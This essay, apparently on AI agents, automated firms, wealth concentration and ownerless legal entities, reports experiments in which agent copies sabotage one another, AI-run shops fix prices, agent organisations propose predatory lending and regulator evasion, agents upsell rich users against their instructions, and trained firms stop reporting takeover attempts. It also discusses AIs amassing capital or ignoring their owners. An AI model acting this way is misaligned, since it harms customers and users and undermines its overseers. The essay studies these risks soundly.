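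Carlier and Davidson searched the economic literature and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. A small change in the models' assumptions can also reverse their results. And nearly all the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In the example above, the owner knows that the manager can either work or slack off. An owner who didn't know that the manager could also sell the company's patents would have designed the wrong contract. Many people who fear AI worry about this kind of surprise, so models that leave it out give them little reassurance.

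Another difficulty, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that incentive pay, the usual way to influence human managers, does not work on an AI agent. That leaves human checks on the agent's actions and built-in limits on what it can do. Carlier and Davidson think this change matters less than it seems, because computing power could replace wages for an AI that had a use for it.

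People can also lose money through an agent that keeps nothing for itself. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options when they infer that the user is rich, even if the user has asked them not to. The paper doesn't assume that the agent wants anything. The extra money goes to the seller, which is usually a company.

Competition could hold rents down, because it's much easier to copy a good AI agent than to train another good manager. But if a few companies supply all the copies, they could raise their prices and keep much of the rent.

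When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano about Hanson's reading, Christiano said the scenario didn't need unusually large rents. AI agents could earn ordinary rents and save them until they had more influence over the future than humans did. Hanson accepts that paid AIs could save their earnings and might eventually control most of the world's capital, so the two disagree less than it first seems. We may be able to use research on agents to estimate roughly how much an agent keeps each year, but not to predict what happens if it never spends any of it.

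### If a few people own nearly everything

Even if people remain the final owners, they may be few. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), which discusses Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and each pair of hands earned more. Once robots can swing the hammers, they argue, this no longer happens, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Eventually almost everything belongs to those who were richest when the change came and who saved the most, or to their heirs.

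Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital were equally productive, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. They expect income to become even more unequal than that, because the assets that would gain most from AI are in fewer hands than wealth in general. Their illustrative figure for income inequality is 0.95, compared with the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

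Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, that would require capital to keep growing forever, so investors would always have to find another machine worth buying. But the fast progress that makes AI good at replacing workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and investors want another 3% for waiting, it has to earn 33% a year. If returns fall below that, capital stops growing and workers keep some share of income, perhaps 20% or 30%. This seems a good objection to the most extreme version of the forecast, but it's less reassuring about inequality, since Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise a long way.

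In a comment on the essay, Kulveit challenges the idea that people will remain the final owners. He expects AIs to end up with the capital, an argument he takes from Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Investors today can buy a small piece of every large company through an index fund. But in a very fast transition, new kinds of assets would appear before anyone could put them into a fund, and AI systems would know far more than people about which ones were valuable. The human share of capital could then shrink towards zero. AI systems can't own property in their own names today, so the owners on paper would presumably be organisations.

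The careers advice group 80,000 Hours is more concerned about power than income. Its *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With an AI workforce, the leaders of such organizations would need far fewer people to cooperate. One company might also get so far ahead in AI that it grew faster than the rest of the world for years, until it had most of the world's resources. No company now earns even 1% of world output. 80,000 Hours accepts that such concentration may never happen, because competition could spread good AI widely, AI self-improvement could stall, and voters and governments would have strong reasons to resist.

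In such a scenario it would be hard to say whether the company or its leaders had won. One test is whether the company would still follow the leaders' orders if they changed their minds. If they ordered it to give its fortune to the public, and it did, they controlled the fortune. If the company's AI systems found reasons not to comply, or the board replaced the leaders before the order went out, it would make more sense to say that the company had won.

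### Why small shareholders could still lose

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander describes a more comfortable forecast, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same return. Each person's share of the world's wealth would then stay what it is today. Someone with one ten-billionth of the world's assets would keep that fraction and could become very rich as the total grew enormously.

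But small investors may not earn the same return as large ones. Some of the best investments are in private companies, which are open mainly to founders, early staff and large funds. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They expect the trend to continue, partly because companies go public to reach more investors, and would have little reason to do so if ordinary people had hardly any money to invest. If large investors earn 20% a year and small ones earn 18%, and both reinvest everything, a small investor's wealth relative to a large one's falls to 43% of its starting level after 50 years.

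Small investors may have to sell their shares to cover living costs. Suppose living costs $10,000 a year, shares return 20%, and nobody has a wage. Someone with $100,000 in shares earns $20,000, lives on half of it and gets richer. Someone with $20,000 in shares earns only $4,000 and has to sell shares to cover the rest. They have $14,000 left after one year, $6,800 after two, and nothing before the end of the third. A person needs at least $50,000 in shares to live on the returns alone, and without wages, someone who falls below that amount has no obvious way to get back above it. For this reason, Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

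Owning a few shares also gives people very little power. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes a scenario in which AI agents manage everyone's money and can copy themselves whenever the work needs more attention. A company they ran would never become too big to manage, so the fastest-growing one could keep absorbing others until a single conglomerate owned everything worth owning. Every investor would still have made money. A reader replied that the largest shareholders could then take what the small ones had, using their influence over the law, monopoly prices or force. Courts protect minority shareholders today, but they can do so only while the majority can't rewrite the law.

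### A race between households and organisations that never spend

Trammell and Patel's reasoning about patient families applies even better to organisations, which don't need to consume and can last indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly. A simple calculation shows how quickly such organisations could overtake people.

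Suppose all assets earn 20% a year and nobody has any other income. Households start with 99% of the assets and spend an amount equal to 5% of their assets each year, so their wealth grows by 15%. Organisations with no human owner start with 1% and spend nothing, so theirs grows by 20%. Each year the organisations gain on the households by a factor of 1.20/1.15, or about 4.3%. They have to close a gap of 99 to 1, which takes

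$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.20/1.15)} \approx 108 \text{ years}$$

If households spend 10%, it takes about 53 years. The table shows what happens when other assumptions change and everything else stays the same.

| Change to the assumptions | Years until the organisations draw level |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Households spend 10% of their assets a year | 53 |
| All assets earn 5% instead of 20% | 94 |
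| The organisations start with 0.1% | 162 |
| Households also hand the organisations 0.5% of their assets a year | 51 |
| The organisations pay out 5% a year, which the recipients spend | Never |
| Households spend 10% and the organisations pay out 5% | 103 |

The rate of return hardly matters, so the calculation doesn't rely on a 20% return lasting for a century, which is implausible because it would make the organisations about 350 million times richer. The result depends mainly on the gap in spending and on anything that moves wealth from households to the organisations. A fee of half a percent a year, which would be fairly ordinary for managing money, cuts the time by more than half. This is Christiano's point about agents that save their rents, since a fee has the same effect here as a gift.

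In the basic case, households would be about 3.6 million times richer than at the start by the time the organisations caught up with them, so they would be worse off only relative to the organisations. They would matter less as customers, because their spending would have fallen from about a quarter of the economy's output to an eighth. The rest would be investment, in which companies buy machines to make more machines.

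The calculation also treats all households as identical. If a few very patient families owned 1% of the assets at the start and spent almost nothing, their wealth would grow as fast as the organisations' wealth, and the two groups would eventually own nearly everything, half each. Whether organisations or a few people end up with most of the wealth may therefore depend on whether the most patient owners are foundations or families. Heirs tend to spend fortunes eventually, but a foundation's charter can forbid it from spending down its assets.

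If the rate of return matters so little, there must be other reasons why ownerless organisations don't already own half the world. One is that people earn wages, so they can spend money and still add to their savings. Another is that most foundations exist to spend money on something. Governments have also intervened. Medieval English monasteries received land as gifts and rarely gave any up, so Edward I restricted such gifts in 1279, and Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their land in the 1530s. Of these obstacles, full automation would remove only wages.

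Governments could still use payout rules. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. Such a rule could limit foundations' share of the world's wealth even if they kept growing, because that share depends on how their spending compares with everyone else's. In the basic case, a 5% rule would hold the organisations' share at 1% forever. Trammell and Patel think this minimum would be nearly meaningless if returns were many times higher, because foundations would keep growing anyway. This argument is about foundations' size rather than their share. The rule would limit foundations' share much less if higher returns led households to spend 10%, and not at all if foundations met it by giving money to one another.

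A tax on all assets, with the proceeds going to households, would put a ceiling on the organisations' share. If the tax takes a fraction τ of everyone's assets each year and households still spend a fraction *s* of theirs, the organisations' share levels off at

$$1 - \frac{\tau}{s}$$

A 2% tax with 5% spending would stop the organisations' share at 60%, which would help households little, while a 5% tax would stop it from growing at all. The tax would have to cover charities, which governments often exempt. Some of Trammell and Patel's other proposals would not limit the organisations' share. An inheritance tax would not apply to a foundation that lasts indefinitely, and a minimum spending rule for rich individuals would help foundations catch up unless they faced an equally strict rule.

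Albrecht argues that workers end up paying for taxes on capital, because savers who can't get the return they want spend their money instead, and companies then have less to invest. This is a serious problem for taxes on households, but much less so for taxes on an organisation that saves everything whatever the return. Such an organisation could still move its investments to another country, and Trammell and Patel point out that high returns make this easy. At 100% a year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes will have twice as much there as in the other within about a year. Most large economies would therefore need to agree on a tax or payout rule, preferably while the organisations still owned 1%.

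## Whether a firm staffed by AI would be more capable than its members

The comparison between households and ownerless organisations assumed that both earn the same return. If the organisations earned 25% a year while households still earned 20%, they would catch up in about 55 years instead of 108. A company that replaced its staff with AI might gain such an advantage, since many weaknesses of human companies come from their staff. People take years to train and need meetings to coordinate, and a company can't copy a brilliant engineer.

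### Patel's automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems, each able to do almost anything a person can. Patel thinks most people focus too much on how clever one such system will be, and too little on what a huge number of them could do together. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms would work.

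The first advantage of a firm staffed by AI is that it could copy its workers. Once an AI had the skills of Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, another copy would cost only the computing power to run it. Google would pay for the training once, so it could afford to train the AI much more deeply than it could train any employee. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, and even its chief executive. Sundar Pichai can't personally supervise 200,000 people, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the company's software. Patel argues that this would end the firm's principal-agent problem, because its workers would have no goal except the firm's profit.

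The copies could also merge what they learn. Patel imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies of itself and learns from their experience through written summaries or direct changes to its internal settings. A human chief executive, by contrast, knows the company mostly from filtered reports. Patel thinks it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing for this AI, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

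Finally, investors could copy the whole firm. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best company of fifty years ago hasn't filled every industry with its descendants. Branwen answered, much as Yudkowsky did, that companies can't copy themselves because they consist of people. An investor could start a hundred copies of a good AI-staffed hardware company, give each one $100 million and a different market, and make more copies of the ones that did best.

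Perfect copying would let AI firms pass on their traits intact, but selection also needs variation, and a hundred identical firms would have none. Someone would have to keep changing the copies and then find out which changes helped. Patel expects the market to reveal which ones did, which limits how fast this can happen, because even if an AI firm could design a car in an afternoon, it would still have to wait for people to buy it.

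Patel also considers whether one firm would take over the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because arranging every piece of work through the market would be expensive, so cheaper coordination inside firms should make them larger. Patel expects AI firms to be much larger than today's companies, but not necessarily to merge into one. A very large firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers will pay for, and the firm needs profits and losses to correct them.

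### DeepMind's account of digital workers

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power. AI can take in and produce information faster than people, think faster when it has more computing power, and hold far more in its working memory. It can also move to a different computer, make exact copies of itself with all its memories, and share what it learns directly with other copies.

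Computing is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and a firm could hire an AI workforce that only the richest companies can afford now.

They treat groups of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and AI that improves AI. In a centralised group, such as an automated corporation, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the firm would need fewer layers of managers. In a decentralised group, agents would buy and sell services and respond to prices, and the market as a whole might solve problems that no participant understood. An automated corporation could also become a group agent in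 List's sense.

It is unclear whether many copies of one model can do what a varied group of people can. Human organisations benefit from both parallel work and specialisation. Genewein and colleagues say that the gains in today's AI groups often come only from parallel work, because the "specialists" are usually the same general model with different instructions. If real specialisation did start to save resources, a group could use what it saved to add members and specialise further, and so keep improving.

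Sharing everything may not be an advantage either. Genewein and colleagues mention an argument by N. Lawrence that people form useful abstractions because they communicate so slowly. Someone who has two minutes to explain a week's work has to decide what mattered. Patel suggests in a footnote that AI workers might likewise do better if they had to compress their thoughts into messages, which is slightly at odds with the essay's prediction of almost no miscommunication.

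### Copies can still disagree, or agree too much

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of how copies of one model behave together. Three copies each received an order to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other's accounts and planting programs that shut down each other's work. One copy planned to disguise its program as a competitor's.

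Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never ended. The setup was harsher than an ordinary workplace because it was impossible to fulfill all the orders. But real departments often have conflicting targets too, so copying a good manager 30,000 times wouldn't by itself end office politics. Someone would also have to write compatible instructions for the copies.

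Copies can also act too much alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. In another run, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all tried to push their jobs through. They made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A group of people might have made mistakes too, but probably not all in the same way.

This matters for the earlier model of a company that asks everyone for an idea and picks the best. If 90% of the variation in quality comes from something all the copies share, the best of 10,000 ideas is only about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The best idea from five or six independent people would be about as far above their own average, though the AI firm's average could be much higher. Ten thousand copies of Jeff Dean would make an extraordinary engineering department, but they might all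 overlook the same flaw. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more than those in its tests, since they will have different histories and come from different companies.

### Finding flaws and building a game

Anthropic also asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had identical instructions and a shared forum, and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work alone, each on a particular section of the code.

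With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated agents therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents. However, the independent agents had to search the core of each project, while the coordinated agents could search anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside the core. Where both groups searched the same code, Anthropic judged them about equally efficient.

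So much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to look, which a lone agent could also have. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the larger group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The coordinated agents did build their own tools and specialise in different types of flaw. Anthropic expects this kind of specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future, but this result is modest evidence for that.

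Searching for flaws suits a group because one agent's mistake doesn't ruin the others' work. In Anthropic's next test, a mistake could do more damage to other agents' work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The games were all bad, with baffling controls and a pace that didn't suit human players. Appointing one agent as chief executive or assigning roles in advance made little difference. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste, so a single agent might well have made a bad game too.

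The way the agents worked is more informative than the games. In groups of 80, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Two newer models completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the most recent model in the test, Sonnet 5, often worked on other agents' files and still got its changes accepted. If that trend continues, AI organisations could improve quickly at work that requires close cooperation, although one model is weak evidence of a trend.

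### Pooling what each agent knows

Patel's firm depends on combining what thousands of copies learn. Psychologists test a small version of this with *hidden profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by using facts that individual members hold alone. For example, four people choosing between two flats might all know that the first is cheap and sunny, while each knows of a different fault, such as damp or a noisy bar downstairs. They will choose correctly only if they mention these faults and take each other's information seriously.

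Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, 400 times for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts got nearly everything right. So the agents could reason well enough, but the groups failed to use information that their members had. Human groups often fail in the same way, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

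This is some of the best evidence against assuming that a firm of AI agents will know everything its members know. But better models may largely solve this problem, since Mythos 5 did far better than the rest. Patel's copies might also share their internal states directly, which these agents couldn't do.

### Raising prices without a meeting

A group of agents can also benefit its owners at other people's expense. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents each ran a shop selling the same product, bought at the same wholesale price. In theory, such shops undercut one another until almost no profit remains. But when the agents had a private channel, they began coordinating almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

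Firms don't need superhuman intelligence to agree not to undercut each other, and human firms have done so for centuries. But AI could make such collusion easier and harder to prove, because agents built on similar models may reach the same price without exchanging a message that a court could read. In the example of the tax-return firm, competition left customers with $40 of the $100 in new value. If rival firms' agents raised prices together, much of that $40 could become profit without the firms producing anything more.

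### More profitable and less ethical

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents that had different roles, communicated and worked towards one goal. In ten of the 12 tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client, and in the other two, an AI software team wrote a program. The researchers chose tasks in which making more money conflicts with treating people well.

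One client was a regional bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the bank's most profitable borrowers because that would be predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The AI organisation proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. Its proposal also included plans to reduce attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

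Across the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

An AI model had graded the proposals, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of them by what each plan would do if carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave organisations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the AI grader had given them 0.42 and 0.85. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings but still clear. The raters were crowdworkers rather than specialists in ethics or law.

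Shen and colleagues think dividing up the work was one cause. An agent that only had to search the web or project revenue didn't consider whether the whole plan was ethical, whereas a single agent saw the whole plan. Agents that did object often had no effect, because others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. On the software team, one agent wrote a method that promoted as much misinformation as possible, and a colleague that had designed a more balanced one approved it without comment. These explanations come mostly from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself, but people who have worked in a large office will probably find them plausible.

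The word "effective" in the paper's title needs some care, because the most profitable proposal on the consulting tasks was often one that a decent adviser would reject. Those tasks came from cases in which American regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. When the researchers switched to Opus 4.5, a newer model, the organisations' ethics deficit on the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, and their business advantage shrank from 0.55 to 0.06. This suggests that the organisations had scored well mainly because they were willing to do things the single agents refused to do, and that they may not have been much better at business. On one of the software tasks, recommending news articles, both gaps were about as large with the newer model as before.

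The results also varied between developers. Organisations of GPT-4.1 agents behaved about as badly as single GPT-4.1 agents in most scenarios. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were much more effective than organisations, because the members couldn't reliably follow instructions such as sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that good behaviour by a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a group. They didn't compare AI organisations with human ones, and the bad behaviour in these scenarios followed examples set by human companies.

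### When a team beats one agent

A fair test gives a single agent as much computing power as the whole team. There is a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win, which is that a summary can't contain more information about a document than the document does. A team therefore loses information whenever one member summarises its work for another, and a single agent avoids this loss if it has read everything and makes perfect use of it. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several linked facts, and found that single agents matched or beat teams given equal amounts of thinking.

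Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams had up to four agents and the same total budget as a single agent. The table gives the single agent's success rate and how much better or worse the teams did relative to it.

| Task | One agent | Worst type of team | Best type of team |
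|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The average effect of using a team was almost zero (−0.3%), but the effect varied widely between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger while a second read the company's official filings and a third studied its operations. A coordinating agent then combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, making a wall from a stone called diorite takes three quick steps, each of which depends on the one before. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and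 the messages about them used up effort that the team needed for thinking.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A more capable agent has less to gain from teammates but still has to coordinate with them. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations it hadn't been fitted to, but it was much worse at predicting the actual scores. The tests used models from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and larger or better-trained teams might do better.

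The division between parallel and sequential work isn't the whole explanation. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that the mathematical case for a single agent assumes it works as well at the end of a long job as at the start. Real models make more mistakes as the text in front of them gets longer. A fresh agent avoids this problem, but its predecessor may leave something important out of the handover. If a job has *L* steps and *H* handovers, the chance of completing it without an error is

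$$P = (1-\eta)^{H}\prod_{t=1}^{L}(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here ε*ₜ* is the chance of a mistake at step *t*, and η is the chance that a handover loses something essential. A single agent has no handovers, but its ε*ₜ* grows as it works.

Anchan and Sen imagine an agent checking the transactions in a ledger. They assume that a single agent's chance of a mistake rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. If a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, the error rate stays between 1% and 2%, but each handover has about a 2% chance of going wrong. These assumptions give the following chances of getting the entire ledger right.

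| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

The work is entirely sequential, yet the team wins easily on long ledgers. Anchan and Sen then tested the idea with a real model. They measured how quickly it got worse and how much it lost at handovers, and calculated, without using the team's results, that teams should start to win at about 10 transactions. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. The test covered only one model and one task.

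An extreme case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes more than a million moves, so an agent that got 99.99% of them right would still make about 105 mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to fresh agents that voted on it, and the system finished without an error. Handovers are easy in this puzzle because the next agent needs to know little beyond the position of the discs. Few business decisions can be handed over so easily. Someone who takes over a difficult negotiation, for example, needs to know what the other side hinted at in earlier talks.

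Running one AI agent several times can work better than using a team of agents. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had AI agents check credit memos against six requirements. On most of the models whose single agent missed any defects, a team of three agents, each checking two requirements, caught somewhat more defects but also raised more false alarms. On some models, running the single agent three times and flagging anything it objected to in any run gave a better balance between catching defects and avoiding false alarms.

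### Larger and better-trained organisations

Recent experiments have used far larger teams. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. With no chief executive, the agents announced which part they would work on, settled overlaps by message, tested their work and added it to a shared version. On the five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128.

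The researchers ran up to 1,024 agents on one of those programs, the document converter pandoc. A single agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 passed 55%. Returns diminished strongly, with the last increase of about four percentage points taking eight times as many agents. The agents also developed a division of labour that nobody had assigned. In the largest group, several specialised in combining other agents' work, and agents that needed work combined could choose whichever specialist answered first.

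These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help most where one agent does badly. But Zhan and colleagues gave every group the same six hours, not the same computing power. A thousand agents working for six hours put in as much total time as one agent working for more than eight months, and it's unclear how much one agent could achieve in those eight months.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to work as a firm, in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists, choose their tools and fire them. Every agent is the same model. During training, the whole firm shared one reward for its results and had to meet a deadline, so splitting up work helped when it saved time. As training went on, the firms created more team leaders, and their agents reviewed one another's work more often.

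The trained firm beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Its score on a set of very hard mathematical proofs rose from 24% to 39%, but it gained nothing on coding. Zarov and colleagues also let a single agent think for as long as the whole firm combined, and that agent recovered about four-fifths of the firm's advantage. The firm reached a similar score in about a third of the time.

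That suggests AI firms may be good at working quickly, which human companies are bad at. An AI firm can apparently get an answer faster by adding workers, at least when the work can be divided. This could matter a lot in a takeover battle or a negotiation with a regulator, even if the firm never produced an idea that one of its members couldn't have reached with more time.

Models also have to learn to work as a firm. When Zarov and colleagues put two models without this training into the same arrangement, each did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks than it had alone. Experiments with untrained teams may therefore underestimate what AI organisations will be able to do.

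The most impressive achievement by a team of agents so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents did the work under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars". If it was $5 million, and costs fall fourfold each year as Genewein and colleagues expect, the same work would cost about $5,000 in five years.

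This team solved a problem that human mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, which no committee of average physicists or chess players could have done. But the agents ran on a model more capable than any that OpenAI had released, and there is no comparison between the team and a single agent using the same amount of computing. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the success came from the organisation and how much from its members.

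### What the owners would know

Patel expects shareholders to have even more trouble overseeing an automated firm than a human one. The AI workers would know everything about the business, while shareholders would know no more than they do now, which Patel describes as "roughly nothing". If the workers pursued something other than the shareholders' interests, the shareholders might never find out.

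Zarov and colleagues have some early evidence about this. They put their trained firms in three situations in which the agents could do something harmful or report a problem to a human. The agents almost always refused to do harm. None of them took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused. But as training went on, the agents became less likely to tell a human about an attempted takeover or a cyberattack. In the third situation, which involved whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that the agents reported less because training never rewarded them for it, and they plan to test this by adding a reward for reporting.

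## Whether an organisation can exist with no people behind it

Patel's automated firm still belongs to shareholders, however little they know about it. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no shareholders or staff. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells the story. Rupert Personless and a few partners set up the Personless Corporation to make small widgets. The company hires workers, opens factories and sells shares to the public. The founders eventually retire and leave professional managers in charge. Then the company buys back all its shares, fires every employee and hands management to computers.

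Dan-Cohen argued that these last changes made very little difference to the company's legal position. It could still own property and enforce its contracts, and it still had to honour them. It went on donating to local charities and political candidates whose policies suited its business. Dan-Cohen thought "person" was a poor metaphor for a corporation, because it lets people avoid looking at what the organisation is really like, and suggested "intelligent machine" instead.

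Like the tax-return firm under a foundation, Personless would have no owner entitled to its profits, but its customers and the tax office could still gain from it.

Other legal scholars have treated the story as implausible because it needs a corporation without human involvement. Reyes replies that machine learning and blockchains (shared digital records that no single party controls) now make something close to that possible. The buyback also has a technical problem, because a company generally can't vote its own shares. Once Personless had bought the last one, nobody could have elected its directors. Later writers found arrangements that might avoid this.

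### Firms that own one another

In *Persons, Things and Corporations* (1999), the economist Katsuhito Iwai points out that a company is both a person and a thing. It owns its factories as a person would, while its shareholders own it as they would own a thing. A company that owned itself would no longer be a thing that anyone else owned. A company can't easily do this alone, but a group of companies can do it by owning one another.

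Suppose twelve firms each hold 5% of every other firm's shares. Each firm then has eleven friendly shareholders with 55% of its votes between them, so outsiders can't remove its managers even if they all vote together. If *n* firms each hold a fraction *h* of each of the others, the fraction of every firm that the group holds is

$$(n-1)\,h$$

If each firm in a group holds 5% of every other firm, the group needs at least twelve firms to own a majority of each member, since eleven would own exactly half. With twenty-one firms, the group would own every member completely.

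| Each firm's stake in each of the others | Firms needed for a majority | Firms needed to own everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52 | 101 |
| 5% | 12 | 21 |
| 10% | 7 | 11 |
| 20% | 4 | 6 |

Iwai had Japan's corporate groups in mind. Japanese competition law generally stops a bank from holding more than 5% of the votes in another company. Small stakes also avoid a rule in Japanese company law that bars a firm from voting its shares in any company that owns a quarter or more of it.

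In both the group of twelve and the pair of companies that owned 90% of each other, outsiders lose control but would still get all the money if every firm kept paying out what it received. In the group of twenty-one, the dividend would circulate forever and no person would receive any of it.

People would still run these firms, though. Each firm's managers would vote its shares in the others, so they would be protecting one another's jobs. The arrangement has worked for Japan's groups as a defence against shareholders, but not a permanent one. They never bought out all their outside shareholders, and since the 1990s they have sold many of their shares in one another, partly because investors and regulators pressed them to.

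### A company whose only member leaves

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to remove the managers too. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American company whose owners are called members. Bayern's example of a suitable business was a vending machine. In outline, the steps are:

1. A woman registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
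3. She transfers the program, the vending machine and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, and the agreement provides that the company will carry on without any members.

The company, not the program, is the legal person, and the program's decisions now count as the company's. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, lists what the program could do through the company, such as owning property, hiring lawyers and spending money on political campaigns. Bayern compared legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on. The company could, for example, register new companies and put other programs in charge of them.

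Her resignation is the weak point, because under the model statute that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, but Matthew Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes do not allow a company to continue indefinitely with nobody in it. Other critics expect judges to find some way to stop such an arrangement, whatever the statutes say.

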